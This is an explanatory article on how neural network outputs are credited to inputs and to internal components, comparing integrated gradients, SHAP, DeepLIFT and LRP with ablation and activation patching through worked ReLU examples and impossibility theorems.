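# Attributing a neural network's output to its inputs and to its internal components

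## What credit to inputs and credit to internal parts each measure

Attribution in neural networks means dividing the credit for an output among the things that contributed to it. Suppose a language model receives the prompt "The Colosseum is in" and continues with "Rome". We can ask which words of the prompt were responsible for the answer, and "Colosseum" is the obvious candidate. We can also ask what the model's internal parts did, for example which ones led from the landmark's name to the city's, and which ones carried the result to the end of the prompt, where the model produces the next word.

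An input attribution is a score for each word, and a component attribution is a score for each internal part. Input attribution developed in explainable AI, a field best known for saliency maps (pictures highlighting the pixels that most influence a classification) and the scoring method SHAP. Component attribution belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer the computation a trained network carries out.

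### The parts of a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which an automated training procedure sets. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a simple non-linear function. This is often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs, called activations, are the next layer's inputs. Engineers choose the layout and the training procedure, but not what each neuron ends up responding to.

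Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers, its embedding. From there on, every token position has its own running total, the residual stream, to which each layer adds. Part of the addition comes from attention heads, which move information between positions: a head compares a "query" from one position with "keys" from others, converts the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and copies over a mixture in those proportions. The rest comes from a block of ordinary neurons, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, which works on each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, write the state after layer $\ell$, leaving out some rescaling, as

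$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ holds the embeddings. Since the state is a sum, it makes sense to ask how much each term put in. After the last layer the model converts the total at the final position into one raw score, a logit, for every token it knows, and then converts the logits into probabilities. For the Colosseum prompt, the number to explain might be the logit of "Rome", or its lead over the logit of "Paris".

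Single neurons are awkward units because many respond strongly to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a separate network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite an activation vector $h$ as $h \approx Dz$. The columns of $D$ form a large dictionary of directions, and training pushes nearly all the entries of $z$ to zero on any one input. Each direction is called a sparse feature. Many sparse features are interpretable, though Barez and colleagues warn that some may have no causal effect on the model's behavior. (In statistics, "feature" has an older sense, an input variable such as a pixel or a table column.) Neurons, attention heads, sparse features and the connections between them can all receive credit. The choice among them determines what *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) calls the granularity of the explanation.

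### Credit to inputs

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) gave the standard definition of attribution to inputs in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Take a network $F$, an input $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_n)$ and a second input $x'$, called the baseline. An attribution is a vector $(a_1, \ldots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to the prediction $F(x)$, relative to the baseline. Crediting "Colosseum" for the output "Rome" involves a comparison with the prompt without that word. The network cannot run with part of its input missing, so the baseline supplies a value to represent the word's absence. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the baseline for images and an all-zero embedding for text.

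The score that takes the least computation is the gradient, $\partial F / \partial x_i$, the rate at which the output changes as feature $i$ changes slightly. One backward pass through the network yields the gradients for all the inputs, and an early kind of saliency map displays them as an image. The gradient compares $x$ only with inputs very close to it, not with a distant baseline. Many people multiply it by $x_i$, which amounts to using a baseline of zero and assuming that the function is linear between that baseline and $x$.

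It often is not. Sundararajan and colleagues use the one-neuron function $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays flat from then on. At the input $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the only feature there is gets no credit, even though moving it from 0 to 2 took the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects the gradient along the whole straight line from the baseline to the input:

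$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\left(x' + \alpha (x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. Its average is one half and the distance is 2, so the credit is 1, which equals the change in the output. The scores always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, where $x'$ is the baseline, the point where the line starts. This property is called completeness. Evaluating the gradient 20 to 300 times is enough to approximate the integral.

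The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its players. Let $v(S)$ be the network's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present and some substitute fills in for the others. With $d$ features in the full set $N$, feature $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!} \left(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right)$$

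If the features are added one at a time in random order, the fraction is the probability that the features added before $i$ are exactly the members of $S$. So $\phi_i$ is the average change in output when $i$ is added. Twenty features make about a million sets, and SHAP is a family of methods for estimating or computing the values without evaluating every set. One version, KernelSHAP, evaluates the network on a sample of sets and fits a weighted linear regression to the results.

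*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes several ways to define a feature's absence in $v(S)$. One can fill in the missing values from a single fixed reference, draw them from a dataset without regard to the features that are present, or draw values that are plausible given those features. The last two options agree when the features are statistically independent, but generally differ otherwise. If income and postcode are related, for example, drawing one without regard to the other will produce combinations that no real person has, and the network's output on those combinations will affect the score.

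The credit each input receives can depend heavily on the baseline, even for a function of two variables. For $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1), with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients and the Shapley value both give one half to each variable. With baseline (1, 0), both give 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$, because only $x_2$ differs from the baseline. Sarpong and Commey regard both answers as correct because they answer different questions. The two methods can also disagree when the baseline is the same. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, which is the smaller number all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value splits the credit equally, because raising either number alone leaves the minimum at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, call the preference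 between the two methods somewhat subjective.

Such differences are common in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Credit to internal parts

Ablation is the oldest way to score a component. It sets the component's activation to zero or to its average over a dataset, then measures how far the output moves. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, find the average slightly more principled because zero is not a special activation value. Their larger complaint is that ablation mixes together components that do different things. While the model processes "The Colosseum is in", its activations encode that the text is English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablating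 a component that matters for any of these will spoil the answer.

Activation patching narrows the question by borrowing the replacement from another run:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one.
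4. Look at what has happened to the logits of "Rome" and "Paris".
5. Repeat for every component of interest.

If the answer shifts towards Paris, the component carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, put this into a formula. For a component $n$, a model $M$ and a measure $L$ of the behaviour, the effect is

$$I(n) = L\left(M(x \mid \text{do}(n \leftarrow n(x')))\right) - L\left(M(x)\right)$$

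where "do" marks the forced replacement and $x'$ is the other prompt. They average this over many pairs of prompts and take the size of the result as the component's contribution.

In activation patching, the other prompt plays the role that the baseline plays in input attribution. If the activations come from an Italian version of the sentence, patching finds where the model represents the language of the text. If one prompt calls for the Colosseum's city and the other for its country, patching finds what determines which of the two facts the model outputs. A component score is therefore incomplete without its reference prompt, just as an input attribution is incomplete without its baseline.

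The direction of the swap also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a made-up circuit (a set of components and connections that together carry out a behaviour) that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". Putting activations from random-word prompts into the "Nobel Peace" run breaks the answer at the head, at the neuron and at each of the two embeddings, so all four are necessary. Putting clean activations into a random-word run restores the answer only at the neuron, because the neuron needs both the head's output and "Peace". Someone who ran only the second experiment would wrongly conclude that the neuron produces the answer alone. When either of two components is enough on its own, the first experiment is the one that misses them, because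 breaking only one changes nothing, while restoring either one brings the answer back. Language models do contain such backups, so a patching score of zero is weak evidence that a component has no role.

Patching every component is also expensive. By the count of Kramár and colleagues, a prompt of 1,024 tokens in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla involves 2.7 billion neuron activations, each of which would need its own run. Attribution patching replaces the runs with an estimate:

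$$\hat{I}(n) = \left(n(x') - n(x)\right)^{\top} \frac{\partial L(M(x))}{\partial n}$$

The estimate for each component is the change in its activation multiplied by the gradient of the output measure with respect to that activation. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for all components. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) applies the same method to the connections between components. Related gradient calculations give the edge weights of an attribution graph, a diagram of the influences among tokens, sparse features and outputs on one prompt.

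The estimate is a linear approximation, so it fails where the network's response is far from linear. Kramár and colleagues found that it misses important components in two situations. The first is when an attention head already puts almost all its weight on one position. The gradient is then close to zero, as with a flat ReLU, even if a different query would redirect the head completely. The second is when a component's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its effect through later layers, so that a small error in estimating either one outweighs the net effect. Their improved version recomputes the attention weights exactly before approximating the rest, and it blocks the gradient through one layer at a time to disrupt the cancellation. They still recommend using the estimate only as a filter, then running the actual patching on the top candidates.

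*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) traces most of the error in attribution patching to the curvature of the function, which one additional calculation can correct for. According to *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), four components account for 80% of the error on test prompts in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

### The same operations on different objects

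The same formulas can be applied to inputs and to internal parts. Applying the attribution patching formula to the input embeddings, with a reference of zero, gives gradient times input with the sign reversed. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) applies integrated gradients, a method for crediting inputs, to internal features. It averages the gradients at steps between zero and a feature's actual activation, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two, as one would for a pixel.

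In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that methods for assigning credit to inputs, components and training examples share the same techniques (perturbation, gradients and linear approximation) and differ mainly in perspective. For inputs and components, the parallels are as follows.

| Operation | On inputs | On components |
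|---|---|---|
| Replace one part and rerun | Occlusion (grey out a patch of the image) | Ablation, activation patching |
| Average over sets of parts | SHAP | Neuron Shapley |
| Take gradients | Saliency maps, integrated gradients | Attribution patching |
| Fit a linear model to the effects of many removals | LIME | COAR |

LIME switches off random groups of input features, fits a linear model to the resulting outputs and uses the model's coefficients as the scores. COAR does the same with groups of components. Zhang and colleagues expect this overlap in methods to be useful in practice, since an empty cell in their fuller version of this table marks a method that nobody has yet applied to that kind of attribution.

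Zhang and colleagues also discuss alternative views. Some people hold that the research areas have different purposes and have done well by developing separately. Separate fields also make it easier to compare input attribution with models that are interpretable by design, and component attribution with methods for pruning networks. Zhang and colleagues agree that this is convenient but reply that unification produces new ideas. Others might object that some methods, such as sparse autoencoders, do not fit the three techniques in the classification. Zhang and colleagues reply that it covers most of the representative methods. A last group points out that different communities mean different things by "attribution", which Zhang and colleagues consider compatible with their own view.

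Their claim is hard to dispute as a claim about arithmetic, but "perspective" understates one difference. The gradient, integrated gradients and the Shapley value depend only on how the output varies with the input, so two networks that compute the same function get the same scores even if their internals differ (a requirement called implementation invariance). Component scores, by definition, depend on those internals. Zhang and colleagues come close to this point when they say that component methods are always specific to a model, and when they suggest that a component attribution might expose neurons with a biased pattern even when the input attribution appears unbiased.

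In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, the philosophers of science Kästner and Crook (2024) start from that difference. They argue that explainable AI has followed a divide-and-conquer strategy, with one method for each situation, and that this cannot add up to an understanding of how a system works as a whole. In their view, that understanding can come only from studying the system's functional organisation, which is what the relevant parts do and how they work together. They connect this to the European Union's AI Act, under which whoever oversees a high-risk system should properly understand its capacities and limitations.

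Kästner and Crook's main illustration is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. When an apple has a paper label reading "phone" stuck on it, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. An input attribution would correctly highlight the label, but in their view it would not explain why the model went by the label instead of the fruit. Researchers who examined CLIP's internals found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes the mistake easy to explain and predict. The example is fair, but it proves slightly less than Kästner and Crook want. A tester who saw the label highlighted in a few photographs could guess that written words override objects and confirm it with more photographs, without examining the network's internals. Knowing about the neurons does, however, give a reason to expect the failure before anyone has seen it.

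In the second, more demanding case, Chris Olah and colleagues studied the image classifier InceptionV1 and isolated a circuit that detects curves, with about 50,000 parameters spread over five early layers. They sorted neurons into families by what each responds to, then followed the connection weights back towards the input, where simple edge filters combine into lines and lines into curves. They used synthetic test images to rule out the possibility that the neurons recognised particular curved objects. Finally, one of the team set the weights of a small network by hand to follow the proposed steps, and it responded to images much as the original did. The reconstruction shows that those steps are enough to produce the behaviour. It cannot show on its own whether other steps would also have been enough, but the team had also derived their account from the original network's weights.

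Kästner and Crook call mechanistic work and the older methods complementary. They concede that studying internal organisation takes far more time and skill, and accept that it may be worthwhile only where the stakes are high. To the worry that large networks may not divide into parts with distinct functions, they reply that this is a matter of degree and can only be settled by trying. They also say that the coordinated use of many methods, whichever methods those are, distinguishes mechanistic work. This brings them closer to Zhang and colleagues than the titles suggest. It also means that component scores such as a ranked list of attention heads, which come from a single method, no more explain how a system works than a saliency map does.

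Papers also differ on whether these are separate kinds of explanation. *Position* (2026), which treats explainable AI as causal inquiry, groups SHAP, saliency maps and mechanistic work together as explanations of how a model turns inputs into outputs. Barez and colleagues separate input attribution from mechanistic work, arguing that input attributions indicate which parts of the input matter but not how the model uses them.

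### Four claims that an attribution might support

Much of this disagreement comes from conflating claims that need different evidence. The narrowest claim is about which inputs mattered, such as that the word "Colosseum", compared with "Louvre", accounts for the model's preference for "Rome". An input attribution addresses this claim directly, for one prompt and one baseline.

A claim about what function the network computes covers its output for every possible input, including prompts about the Louvre, a misspelt Colosseum or a landmark that does not exist. Scores for one prompt give little evidence about those cases, and even scores for a thousand prompts leave the others open unless there is some reason to think the pattern continues. The function also doesn't specify what happens between input and output.

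Ablation and patching are suited to finding where in the network a computation happens, but a positive result needs careful interpretation. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a component in a late layer has already received everything the earlier layers computed, so restoring it can restore the answer even if it only passes a result along. Circuits also usually explain only part of a behaviour, typically 60 to 80% of its variance according to Barez and colleagues.

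The most ambitious claim concerns the algorithm, the steps and intermediate quantities by which the network gets from input to output. A program can multiply two small whole numbers by looking up the answer in a stored table or by repeated addition. Both methods compute the same function, and the two numbers matter equally in each, so neither fact reveals which method the program uses. Knowing which part of the program was active would not reveal it either, without knowing what that part was doing. Only repeated addition produces running totals, so the evidence has to show whether those totals exist and whether changing one of them changes the answer by the amount that repeated addition predicts.

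## Three networks that return the larger of two numbers

The difference between a function and an algorithm appears even in networks small enough to work through on paper. Take the function $\max(x_1, x_2)$, which returns the larger of two numbers, and assume that neither number is negative. Each of these networks computes it with a single layer of ReLU neurons, called hidden units because they sit between the input and the output:

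$$\begin{aligned}
A &= \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_2) \\
B &= \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) + \text{ReLU}(x_1) \\
C &= \tfrac12\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \tfrac12\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \tfrac12\text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)
\end{aligned}$$

Network A starts with $x_2$ and adds the amount by which $x_1$ exceeds it, if any. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) uses nearly the same identity, $\max(x, y) = \text{ReLU}(x - y) + y$, to rewrite networks that contain a max operation. Network B swaps the roles of the two inputs. Network C treats them alike, adding half the distance between them to their midpoint, which is half their sum. Computing the distance takes two ReLU units because each responds to a difference of only one sign. For the input (3, 1), A computes 2 + 1, B computes 0 + 3, and C computes 2 + 1 + 0.

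### Scores for the inputs and for the hidden units

At (3, 1), a small increase in $x_1$ raises the output by the same amount, while a small change in $x_2$ has no effect, so the gradient is (1, 0). The zero for $x_2$ has a different cause in each network. In A, an increase in $x_2$ lowers $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ by as much as it raises $\text{ReLU}(x_2)$. In B, $x_2$ feeds only a unit that is off. In C, the midpoint rises by half the increase in $x_2$ and the distance term falls by the same amount. The gradient adds up the effects along all the routes from an input to the output, and for $x_2$ the total is zero in all three networks.

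On the straight line from the baseline (0, 0) to (3, 1), $x_1$ is the larger number, so the gradient is (1, 0). Integrated gradients therefore gives 3 × 1 = 3 to $x_1$ and 1 × 0 = 0 to $x_2$. The Shapley values require four outputs: 0 with neither number present, 3 with $x_1$ alone, 1 with $x_2$ alone and 3 with both. If $x_1$ comes first, it adds 3 and $x_2$ adds nothing. If $x_2$ comes first, it adds 1 and $x_1$ adds the remaining 2. Averaging over the two orders gives 2.5 to $x_1$ and 0.5 to $x_2$. Both methods use only the values and slopes of the maximum, so each gives the same result for all three networks.

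Ablation does not. Setting each hidden unit to zero in turn, in the order they appear in the formulas, lowers the output by the amounts in the last column.

| Network | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Shapley values | Drop from ablating each unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (3, 0) | (2.5, 0.5) | (2, 1) |
| B | (1, 0) | (3, 0) | (2.5, 0.5) | (0, 3) |
| C | (1, 0) | (3, 0) | (2.5, 0.5) | (2, 1, 0) |

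Network B differs from the other two because one of its units produces the whole output and the other is idle. A and C have the same non-zero drops, even though the 2 in A is the excess of $x_1$ over $x_2$ and the 2 in C is the midpoint. The ablation scores therefore distinguish A from its mirror image, B, but not from C, which uses different intermediate quantities.

The match between A and C is partly luck. It occurs only when one number is three times the other, and at (5, 1) the drops are (4, 1) for A and (3, 2, 0) for C. Ablating at several inputs would therefore show that the networks differ, but not what each unit does. To learn that, one has to work out what the unit computes, from its weights or from its activations on many inputs, and then test that interpretation.

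Copying activations between runs can test whether the unit with a drop of 2 holds the excess of $x_1$ over $x_2$. The pair (6, 4) has the same excess as (3, 1) but a different midpoint. If the unit holds the excess, copying its activation from a run on (6, 4) into the run on (3, 1) should leave the output at 3. The output stays at 3 in A but rises to 6 in C, because the unit in C holds the midpoint, which the copy changes from 2 to 5.

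### From the function to the algorithm

No method that uses only a network's function can tell the three networks apart. Trying more inputs, changing the baseline or combining several such methods does not help, because each score is the same for every network with that function.

Even the gradient at every possible input would not show which algorithm a network uses. Adding up the slopes along a path from (0, 0) to any other point gives the change in the function between them, so the gradients determine the function up to a constant. Scores at a handful of inputs may not determine even that much. A, B and C all compute the same function, so knowing it completely would still leave at least three possible algorithms.

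Scores for pairs of inputs have the same limit. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, object that ordinary attributions leave out how features combine. Their example is a network for "exclusive or", whose output is high when exactly one of two inputs is on. With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gives identical scores when both inputs are on and when both are off, while an interaction score distinguishes the two cases. For the maximum at (3, 1), a simple interaction score subtracts what each number yields alone from what they yield together, which gives 3 − 3 − 1 = −1. The negative score shows that the two numbers partly substitute for each other, but it is the same in all three networks, so it does not distinguish them.

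In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a statistical version of the argument, using networks with noisy units. They compare a recurrent network, in which four units feed back into one another, with a chain in which signals only move forward. Two time steps after an input arrives, both networks have exactly the same probability of each output, so no number of input-output trials at that delay can distinguish them. Recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four. He, Wu and colleagues prove that for every recurrent network and any chosen delay, there is a forward-only network with the same input-output behaviour. They also find that if even one of four units goes unrecorded, networks with different mechanisms can produce identical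 data.

Ordinary training produces this variety too. He and colleagues examined 30 recurrent networks that had learned, with 100% accuracy, to track whether a sequence of bits has so far contained an odd number of ones. They copied the activations of a set of hidden units from a run on one sequence into a run on another, then checked whether the output followed the first sequence. The smallest set that succeeded more than 90% of the time had two units in ten networks, three units in nineteen, and four units in one. The number of units is a crude measure of a mechanism, and a network may contain several sets that work, but even this difference could not be detected from the networks' accuracy.

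Some internal differences don't matter for the algorithm. Doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving the weight out of it changes the parameters but leaves each step of the calculation essentially the same. A good description of the algorithm should stay the same after that change, but it should differ between A and C. Whether A and B count as one algorithm or two depends on whether it matters which input comes first. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) offers a way to estimate whether two models share a mechanistic interpretation without first interpreting either of them.

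### Why implementation invariance became an axiom

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, who developed integrated gradients, considered examining a network the way one would examine code written by a person (*Gradients of Counterfactuals*, 2016). This seemed hard to them because a network's reasoning is spread over many units, so they probed it with scaled-down copies of the input. They added that attribution should ideally depend only on what a network computes, not on its internals, and in 2017 they made this a formal requirement, the axiom of implementation invariance.

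They illustrated it with two networks that subtract 1 at different stages:

$$\begin{aligned}
f &= \text{ReLU}\left(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\right) \\
g &= \text{ReLU}\left(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\right)
\end{aligned}$$

The quantities inside the outer ReLU differ only when $x_1$ is below 1, where neither is positive, so both networks return 0. At (3, 1) both return 1. With (0, 0) as the baseline, integrated gradients attributes 1.5 to $x_1$ and −0.5 to $x_2$ in both networks, because the output stays at zero for the first half of the line from the baseline to the input and then has slope 1 in $x_1$ and −1 in $x_2$.

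One reason for the axiom is that the definition of input attribution does not mention the implementation. Another is that a network with more parameters than it needs can represent the same function in several ways, and the random starting values may decide which one training produces. If a bank trained its credit model twice and got the same function both times, an applicant could fairly object to two different explanations for the same refusal. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn similarly argue that without the axiom, the scores may carry information about things such as the network's architecture.

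The axiom is also useful in practice, because a method that uses only the function can compare models with different architectures on equal terms. Some of these methods, including KernelSHAP, only need to query the model. New methods still aim to satisfy the axiom. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which computes attributions along causal paths, proves that its scores are the same for any two models with the same behaviour, provided that the causal assumptions stay fixed. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) treats the axiom as a given because it defines attributions on functions, but notes that methods could also take the implementation into account.

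The axiom excludes information about the steps, which can matter when a network receives untested inputs. Networks A, B and C agree only when neither number is negative. For (−1, −2) the right answer is −1, but A returns 1, B returns 0 and C returns 0.5. Anyone who knew the three formulas could have predicted these errors, but input scores gathered on non-negative numbers would not have shown that the networks could err or diverge.

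Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that they had not addressed "the logic employed by the network" or interactions between features. They claimed that only one family of methods satisfies a set of axioms including implementation invariance, and that integrated gradients is the only symmetric member of that family. Other researchers later found counterexamples, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn proved corrected versions of the claims from different sets of axioms. That dispute is about which function-based method to prefer, so it does not affect the argument about algorithms.

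Gradients satisfy the axiom wherever they exist, but the maximum has no gradient where its two inputs are equal. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn point out that integrated gradients is therefore undefined for the input (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), because the two numbers are equal at every point on the line from the baseline to the input. Software may still return scores. If it follows the common convention that a ReLU has slope zero at zero, the scores are (0, 1) for A, (1, 0) for B and (0.5, 0.5) for C.

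### Input scores that do depend on the implementation

Exact ties are rare, but some methods break the axiom at ordinary inputs, so their scores might contain information about the algorithm. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and passes it back layer by layer, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed it. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) notes its recent use on transformers. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) introduced DeepLIFT in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. DeepLIFT also works backwards, but it distributes the difference between each unit's activation and its activation on a reference input.

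DeepLIFT's basic rule, called Rescale, gives different scores for the networks $f$ and $g$. It multiplies the credit at each ReLU by the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. In $f$, the outer ReLU's input goes from −1 to 1 while its output goes from 0 to 1, so half the credit passes through and the scores are (1.5, −0.5). In $g$, the outer ReLU's input and output both go from 0 to 1, so all the credit passes through. But $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$ has already reduced the contribution of $x_1$ from 3 to 2, so the scores are (2, −1). Sundararajan and colleagues report the same scores for LRP.

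They trace the problem to the chain rule. Multiplying and adding the slopes of the individual steps gives the slope of the whole function, however one divides the calculation into steps. Ratios of finite changes generally don't combine this way when several inputs meet in one unit. The ratio at that unit depends on all of those inputs together, so the total depends on how the network groups its steps.

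The objection has some force here, because ablation doesn't distinguish $f$ from $g$. In both networks, removing the hidden unit fed by $x_1$ lowers the output by 1, and removing the one fed by $x_2$ raises it by 1. DeepLIFT does distinguish them, but nobody could work out from (2, −1) that the network subtracts 1 before comparing the inputs, and DeepLIFT finds no difference among A, B and C.

| Method and rule | A | B | C |
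|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | (2.5, 0.5) | (2.5, 0.5) | (2.5, 0.5) |
| LRP, ε-rule | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| LRP, $z^+$-rule | (2, 1) | (3, 0) | (2.5, 0.5) |

*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) explains the (3, 0) entries. The ε-rule divides credit in proportion to all contributions, positive and negative. Ancona and colleagues prove that in ReLU networks this amounts to multiplying the gradient by the input, and that Rescale with a zero baseline does the same if the network has no additive constants. The ε-rule gives even $f$ and $g$ the same scores, (3, −1), so whether LRP breaks the axiom depends on the rule. RevealCancel handles positive and negative contributions separately and averages over the order in which they are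 added. Shrikumar and colleagues designed it for cases such as taking the minimum of two numbers, where Rescale gives all the credit to the smaller one.

Only the $z^+$-rule distinguishes the three networks. It divides a unit's credit in proportion to the positive contributions and ignores the negative ones. In A, the output of 3 splits into 2 for $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and 1 for $\text{ReLU}(x_2)$. Since $x_2$ contributes negatively to the first unit, $x_1$ receives all of its credit of 2, and $x_2$ receives the credit of 1 from the second.

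The three results can also be computed from the function alone, as what each number adds when $x_2$ comes first (2, 1), when $x_1$ comes first (3, 0), and on average over both orders (2.5, 0.5). The last pair are the Shapley values of the maximum, which are the same whichever network computes it, so someone who saw the score (2.5, 0.5) could not infer that the network calculates a midpoint.

The $z^+$-rule also responds to changes that don't affect the output. If we add a third input $x_3$ to network A, along with two new units that cancel, $+\text{ReLU}(7x_3)$ and $-\text{ReLU}(7x_3)$, the output is still the larger of $x_1$ and $x_2$. But when $x_3 = 1$, the positive contributions are 2, 1 and 7, so the irrelevant input receives 70% of the credit, and a larger weight would bring its share arbitrarily close to 100%. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic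 Evaluations* (2023) shows the same effect in VGG19, an image classifier, where a change that preserved the network's function moved nearly all the credit to parts of the image with no connection to the output.

The rule can be just as insensitive to changes that do matter. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) show that the $z^+$-rule divides credit at each layer according to a table of non-negative shares, and that multiplying many such tables pushes every result towards a single pattern. In a deep network, the later layers therefore affect little more than the overall scale of the map, although the last layer determines which class scores highest. In the classifier VGG-16, the $z^+$ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same image were almost identical. Sixt and colleagues found similar convergence in every method of this type they tested except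 DeepLIFT, whose rule lets positive and negative credit mix. DeepLIFT also converged when they removed the mixing.

Such maps can still look convincing. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers an explanation for why these methods produce readable maps that do well in tests that cover parts of the image, yet hardly change when one randomises the network's parameters.

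## Equal SHAP values, opposite responses to a change in the input

Even complete knowledge of a network's function does not determine which algorithm the network uses to compute it. A single attribution usually gives much less information than that, because it does not determine how the function behaves near the input being explained. For example, suppose a model's only input is a loan applicant's income $x$, rescaled so that the baseline is 0 and the applicant is at 1, and its output is an approval score. Each of the following models consists of two straight pieces that meet at $x = 0.5$.

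| Model | Up to 0.5 | After 0.5 | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Credit to income | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $x$ | $x$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| B | $4x$ | $3 - 2x$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| C | $2 - 3x$ | $x$ | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1.1 |
| D | $1 + 2x$ | $3 - 2x$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

With only one feature, the Shapley value and integrated gradients both equal $f(1) - f(0)$, so income gets an attribution of 1 in models A and B. But raising income from 1 to 1.1 raises A's score and lowers B's, so an applicant can't tell from the positive attribution whether earning more would help.

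SHAP can also assign income different credit in models that behave identically near the applicant. A and C are the same function from 0.5 upwards, yet income's credit has opposite signs in the two models. Income gets no credit in D, although D's score falls as steeply as B's. All of these credits are correct as comparisons between the applicant and the baseline. They mislead only when someone reads them as predictions of how a small change in the applicant's income would affect the score.

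### A theorem about complete and linear methods

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that such pairs of models exist around practically any input, for any attribution method with two common properties. The first is completeness, the property that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, which here may be a whole distribution $\mu$ of inputs:

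$$\sum_j \Phi_j(f, \mu, x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}[f(X)]$$

For integrated gradients, $\mu$ is usually a single point, and for SHAP it is usually the training data. The second property, linearity, applies to models without interactions, where $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$. It requires each feature to get the score it would get if its own term $f_j$ were the whole model. (Linearity often means, more broadly, that the scores for a sum of any two models are the sums of their scores.) In a model without interactions, any method with both properties must give feature $j$ the score $f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

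The theorem also needs two assumptions. First, the feature can take values outside the neighbourhood of interest, and the baseline puts some probability there. A single training example outside the neighbourhood is enough. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size qualify because they can represent any piecewise linear function.

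Bilodeau and colleagues then treat the reader of an attribution as someone running a statistical test. The null hypothesis might be that the output rises with income near the applicant, and the alternative that it falls. The test receives only the attribution, and returns a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. Its specificity is the lowest probability of keeping the null hypothesis among all the models for which it is true. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability of rejecting it among all the models for which the alternative is true. Someone who ignores the attribution and rejects with probability $\tau$ has a sensitivity of $\tau$ and a specificity of $1 - \tau$. According to the theorem, no test based on a complete and linear attribution can guarantee anything better:

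$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

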